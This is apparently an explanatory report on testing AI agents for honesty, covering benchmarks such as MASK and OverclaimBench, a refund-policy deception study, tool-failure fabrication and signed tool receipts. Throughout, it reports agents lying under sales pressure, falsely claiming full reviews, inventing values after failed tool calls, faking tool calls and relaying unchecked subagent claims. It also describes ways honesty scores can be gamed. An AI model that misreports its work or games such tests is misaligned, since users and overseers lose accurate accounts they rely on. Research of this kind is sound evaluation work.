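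Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A laptop agent that was sure of 60 days could meet all of these requirements without opening the policy. But the constitution also asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes doing careful work even when nobody will check it and being honest about what it did and didn't do. The requirement to work carefully gives the agent a reason to open the policy, and the requirement to be honest about its work rules out the false report.

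A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed checking more directly, by telling models to use tools to gather any information they needed and to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user did. It ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, the laptop agent's "60 days" was the worst kind of reply. Adding "I haven't checked" would have made it a hedged wrong answer, one place higher, and reading the policy would probably have led to a confident right answer.

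## What honesty tests compare an agent's statements with

Rules like these help customers only if someone can check whether an agent follows them. Nobody can observe an agent's beliefs directly, so an honesty test has to compare the agent's statements with something that stands in for them. Testers have used the answers a model gives to neutral questions, the judgment it expresses while reasoning, and the record of what it did. The laptop agent's reply can pass one of these tests and fail another.

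### Answers to neutral questions

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, find out what a model believes by asking it when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a statement with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement.
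2. In a fresh conversation, with only the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer, if any, each reply commits to.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure, *S*, with the neutral answer, *B*. If *S* ≠ *B*, the test counts a lie.

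If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the test records that the model has no belief and so did not lie. It counts evasive replies separately. Another score, for accuracy, compares *B* with the truth. Ren and colleagues accept that lying requires an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the situations rather than checking for it in each reply.

The ten leading models highlighted in early 2025 lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of examples. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Later models have done much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of an Anthropic report on its models, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also includes the test.

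MASK scores only one fact per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model may tell the truth about that fact and lie about something else. When another model judged the full transcripts, it often found lies in replies that MASK had labeled honest. Similarly, a test of the laptop agent that scored only its statement about the return period would miss a false claim of "I checked."

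### One reply with two scores

A chatbot without tools answers neutral questions mostly from its weights. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes MASK as a test of whether a model contradicts the knowledge in its weights. But an agent can look things up, so the tester has to decide whether to let it use its tools when answering the neutral questions.

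Suppose the shop has told the agent to protect laptop sales, and the agent tells a customer "60 days" without opening the returns policy. The tester then neutrally asks the agent three times how long customers have to return a laptop.

| How the tester asks | Neutral answers | Score for "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 60, 60, 60 | Honest, but inaccurate |
| Tools on, and the agent opens the policy every time | 30, 30, 30 | A lie |
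| Tools on, and the agent opens the policy once | 30, 60, 60 | No belief, so no lie |

The agent told the same customer "60 days" in all three rows, so with tools on, the score mostly measures how often the agent looks things up. If it opens the policy 95% of the time, the chance that all three of its answers are "30 days" is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the test will probably count what it told the customer as a lie. If it opens the policy 5% of the time, there is an 86% chance that it answers "60 days" all three times and passes as honest. If it opens the policy half the time, its answers will usually disagree, and the test will score it as having no belief.

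Ren and colleagues avoid pressure prompts that present new evidence, because the model might reasonably change its mind between the two answers, and the mismatch wouldn't then be a lie. This is also a good reason to leave the tools off during the neutral questions. If the agent opens the policy then, it learns the figure after it has already made its statement, so a mismatch wouldn't show that it lied.

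Turning the tools off isn't enough, though, if the agent read something before it replied. In the open-file case, a fresh conversation would leave out the policy, so the agent might say "60 days" from its weights and pass. MASK handles a similar problem by skipping the neutral questions when the facts are already in the prompt and treating those facts as what the model believes.

A tester could instead copy the agent's whole conversation up to the moment it replied, ask the neutral question there, and throw the copy away. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) uses this method to ask agents, at each step of a task, how useful their latest search results were and whether they should continue. The copy would contain exactly what the agent had read. With the tools off, the laptop agent would presumably say 60 if the file was unopened and might say 30 if it was open. But the question itself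 may make the model reconsider, so its answer may not match what it thought when it spoke to the customer.

### Verifying what a customer-service agent knew

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar check to agents much like the shop's. It covers 112 cases in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and vehicle recalls. In 64 of them, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would prefer not to give, and in the other 48, refusing is correct.

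Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a factual question about what the customer is owed. It is told in the prompt that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. If it answers correctly, it talks to a simulated customer with a private instruction from the company. In the refund cases, the company instructs it to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation" but does not mention lying. The test counts a lie only if a judging model can quote a false statement from the agent's own messages.

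Across 18 models, the rate of lying under this pressure ranged from zero to about 54%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half of the conversations. When the company simply asked for an accurate answer, none of the 16 models with reported results made false claims more than 2.1% of the time. That makes it hard to blame the lies on ignorance. (An instruction to use "any means available" comes fairly close to asking for lies, so these rates may be higher than an ordinary sales target would produce.)

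The initial question covers only what the customer is owed. The judge also counts other false statements, such as an invented fee, which the model might not have known were false. For 15 models, the rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% when the study counted only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed. Even this doesn't isolate lies about the entitlement, because the agent may have withheld that information and lied about something else.

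The test avoids the tools-on, tools-off problem by putting the policy and the record in the prompt for both the initial question and the conversation. Every case is therefore like the open file, and the results don't cover policies an agent could have read but didn't. If a tester kept the policy in the prompt for the initial question but moved it to a folder for the conversation, the tester would be verifying knowledge that the agent no longer had in the conversation.

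### The judgment of the model that speaks

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose that developers treat dishonesty as a software defect. In their definition, a system has an honesty bug if it openly states something that goes against what it judges to be true when it makes the statement, in a situation that calls for faithful communication. For an AI agent, what counts is the judgment of the language model responsible for the claim.

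Let *p* be a statement, such as "all the tests passed". *F* is 1 if the situation calls for faithful communication and 0 if it doesn't. *S*(*j*, *p*) is 1 if the model judges *p* true and 0 if it judges *p* false, and *S*(*y*, *p*) is 1 or 0 depending on whether the final output affirms or denies *p*. There is an honesty bug if

*F* = 1 and, for some *p*, *S*(*j*, *p*) ≠ *S*(*y*, *p*)

The definition applies only if the model has a definite view of *p* and the output states one clearly. It also excludes omissions and differences in confidence. An agent that plays a werewolf in the party game Werewolf can claim to be a villager without an honesty bug, because the game permits deception. A model that invents a reference and judges it to be real has made a factual error, not an honesty bug.

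Xiao and colleagues' main example is an agent that runs a set of software tests and has to report whether they all passed. The log shows that one failed. The model notes the failure in its reasoning just before telling the user that all the tests passed, which is evidence of an honesty bug. If the reasoning is missing, the log still proves that the report is false, but it doesn't show what the model judged when it wrote the report. Xiao and colleagues call the verdict on honesty "inconclusive" in that case, which is better than assuming that the model was honest or dishonest.

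Now suppose the harness drops the failed test when it shortens the conversation before the final report. The model may then conclude that everything passed and say so. Xiao and colleagues describe this as faithfully reporting a mistaken judgment. The developer should fix how the harness handles old results, since training the model to be more honest wouldn't help. The same is true of the dropped file in the laptop case.

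By this definition, the agent that never opened the policy has no honesty bug either, as long as its reasoning shows that it thought the limit was 60 days. If its reasoning doesn't mention the limit, the test is inconclusive, although a false report of checking the policy might still be a bug. This is close to the view that an agent's beliefs are those held by the part that produces its statements. Xiao and colleagues propose a research program and report no experiments, so we don't know how often real tests would be inconclusive.

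Xiao and colleagues accept only a model's original reasoning as direct evidence of what it judged. Testers could often lack this evidence, because many companies show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a model does. Xiao and colleagues cite a report in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside server, although its reasoning described replying without using any tools. Testers can use answers to later questions as indirect evidence, but only if they can argue that the answers reflect what the model judged earlier.

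The customer-service study tried to read the judgment from the model's internal activity instead, using two models and 16 simple questions about whether a customer was entitled to something. At the end of the question, an internal signal for "yes" was about equally strong under honest and deceptive instructions, but when the model began to answer, the signal was weaker under deceptive instructions. According to the study, this signal isn't a direct measure of belief.

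### The record of what the agent did

Some claims can be tested without finding out what the model believes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, which checks agents' reports of their work against logs of their tool calls. It counts overclaiming regardless of why the agent overclaimed or whether the agent's conclusions are right.

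The researchers gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to read. The agents had to audit a billing service, review a company's cloud settings, decide whether payments software was ready for release, vet a set of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work. All the files for each task fit in the model's context, nobody told the agents to lie, and the instructions asked them to say what their review had covered. Most models did each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

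In the test, an agent gets credit for a file if a tool result contains even one line unique to that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into the categories below. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
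|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | Not applicable | 32.4% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and only 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the extra misses came from unread evidence rather than from the false claim. Agents that admitted to gaps in their review missed even more defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

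Grok 4.6 looks most honest if only explicit false claims count, but Claude Opus 5 does if failing to mention the gap in a review counts too. Grok 4.6 claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 made false claims in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in all the others. Xiao and colleagues' definition would cover only the explicit claims, and only with evidence of what the model judged.

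The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Five tasks are also too few to represent all the work agents do. But every model was misleading in at least half of its incomplete reviews, so the problem isn't confined to one company's models.

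It also affects agents whose MASK scores might seem irrelevant. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set itself a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The model's report played down the MASK result because it was meant for coding agents. OverclaimBench suggests that coding agents need honesty tests at least as much as chatbots do, though MASK may not be the right one.

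### When a tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's reply with what its tool returned. They asked the agent for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a made-up bank account. They forced it to call the tool and made every call fail. They counted a reply as dishonest if the agent gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or refused and gave a false reason, such as a nonexistent company policy.

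The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), was dishonest in 14.1% of its replies to 688 questions when given instructions typical of a working product. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| A cut-off result, marked as a success | 3.5% |
| An empty result, marked as a success | 8.1% |
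| A result without the needed field, marked as a success | 14.0% |
| An out-of-date or unavailable value, marked as a success | 18.6% |
| Garbled text, marked as a success | 23.3% |
| A blacked-out value, marked as a success | 45.3% |

The overall rate fell to 0.87% with a short added instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and to choose FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. An instruction to check the result, without naming a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Giving the model an acceptable alternative to answering seems to have mattered most. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

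These replies may not all have been dishonest in the sense of contradicting a belief. A model that reads an empty result as a balance of zero may have misunderstood it, and Xiao and colleagues would want evidence of its judgment before calling that an honesty bug. The model never misreported a failure marked as an error, but it often misreported failures it had to notice itself, which suggests that much of the problem was that it didn't notice them.

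Even a test based on records needs enough context to interpret them. Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 other questions because they asked for something the tool was never meant to provide. In those cases "I can't access that" could be true, but a judging model without information about the tool's purpose would label it a false excuse. A person checked ten such refusals that the model had labeled false and didn't confirm any of the labels.

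### "I checked" and "it is 60 days"

In the false report, "I checked" is a claim about what the agent did, so the tool log can show whether it is true if the agent has no other way to open the file. "It is 60 days" is a claim about the shop, so the log can show only that the agent had no source for the figure. The figure could still be right, and the agent may sincerely believe it.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that automates this comparison. Whenever the harness runs a tool, it creates a receipt that records the tool, the time and the result, along with key facts such as names, counts and prices. The harness signs each receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge receipts. Software then compares each claim in the agent's reply with the receipts and marks any claim without evidence as ungrounded.

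For the false report, the software would find no receipt for opening the policy, so it would flag "I checked" as false. It would mark "60 days" only as ungrounded. If the agent had opened the policy, the receipt could record "30 days", and the software would flag the mismatch.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared replies, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Real agents may make errors that are harder to spot than planted ones. But signed receipts, unlike ordinary logs, protect against faked tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300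 transcripts.

The order of events also matters. If the agent tells the customer "I checked" and opens the policy a minute later, the finished log contains the right tool call, but the statement was false when the agent made it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use everyday applications, therefore compares their reports with a time-ordered record of what they had seen and done.

A log also can't prove that an agent paid attention. In the proof-reviewing task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. The log would support the claim that the model opened the file. But whether it checked the proof depends on what it did with the text, so the claim to have checked it is partly about the model's judgment.

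### When another agent did the reading

Many agents now hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that report back. Suppose the shop's agent asks a subagent to check the policy. The subagent doesn't open the file but reports "Checked, 60 days", and the main agent tells the customer, "I checked, it is 60 days." The main agent's context gives it some reason to believe this. If it trusted the subagent, its claim would not be an honesty bug under Xiao and colleagues' definition, even though the log of the whole system would show that neither agent opened the file.

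Smyth and colleagues treat anything a subagent read as read by the agent. This is fair to an agent that delegates properly, since a manager can say "we reviewed every file" without having read them all herself. But it also lets the test use evidence the main agent never saw. They define overclaiming by the evidence in the agent's own context but measure it using the whole team's evidence, and the two can differ when a subagent misreports its work. They also cite a report on Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

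To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% without subagents to 97.3% with them, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

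Misleading reviews fell from about 46% of all runs without subagents to about 31% with them, because fewer reviews were incomplete (195 out of 600, down from 342). But an incomplete review was more likely to go undisclosed when the main agent used subagents. To tell whether the main agent hid a gap or never knew about it, a tester would need to compare its claims with both what the subagents read and what they told it.

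### What each boundary rewards

If a company cares about an honesty score, what the test compares statements with affects how the company builds its agents. Suppose the shop's agent answers 1,000 questions about returns. In 80 answers, it gives an old return period because it didn't open the policy. In 5 others, it has read the correct period but deliberately gives a longer one to save a sale.

A test with a narrow boundary, which counts only what is in the context, finds 5 lies. The easiest way to improve that score is to keep the policy out of the context. The agent would then unknowingly give the same 5 customers the wrong figure, and the test would find no lies. A developer could get a similar result by having the harness drop failed tests from its summaries, or by using a subagent that reports only good news. A company could also produce such a system unintentionally by keeping whichever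 version of its agent scores best.

A test with a wide boundary, which counts everything in the agent's stores, finds 85 lies. It exposes the missing policy, but it also labels 80 out-of-date answers as lies. If a better search tool cuts the out-of-date answers from 80 to 20, the count drops from 85 to 25, although the agent deceives as many customers as before. The 5 real lies would be easy to overlook in either total. The shop could also improve its score by deleting old records, because the test can't compare answers with records that no longer exist.

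The wide boundary also makes honesty depend on luck. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a mathematical study of how to get AI systems to report what they know, argues that honesty is always attainable, even for an agent with limited knowledge. That would no longer be true if every fact in the agent's stores counted as a belief. An agent could run several sensible searches, miss the right passage, give its best answer in good faith, and still fail the honesty test.

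Tests that rely on the model's reasoning also give developers an incentive to hide that reasoning, or to train the model until its reasoning no longer mentions anything awkward. Either would reduce the number of honesty bugs the test finds without making the model more honest. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against training directly on the reasoning that a test uses. They also want testers to report how many cases they could assess, so that readers can tell whether fewer bugs were detected only because more cases were inconclusive.

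Records are harder to game, but an agent could still get full credit on OverclaimBench for opening every file by printing only the first line of each. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. An agent could also avoid overclaiming by ending every report with "I may not have read everything", which would be of little use. A tester can prevent this by requiring the agent to list the files it didn't open.

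Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders see only the final report during training, they may reward a claim of full coverage more than an admission of gaps. OpenAI blamed a similar problem for its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Graders who could see the tool log could at least check whether a claim of full coverage was true.

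A tester can avoid relying on a single boundary by asking the laptop question with the policy in three different places:

| Where the tester puts the policy | What "60 days" would suggest |
|---|---|
| In the context | The agent misread the limit or is willing to misstate it |
| In a folder the agent can open | The agent doesn't look when it should, if it answers without opening the file |
| Nowhere | The agent guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know |

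Moving the policy out of the context wouldn't help the shop here, because the tester decides where the policy goes. If the agent says "30 days" in the first case and "60 days" in the second, the developer should work on how the agent looks things up. If it says "60 days" in the first case only when a sale is at stake, it is lying, which a better search tool won't fix.
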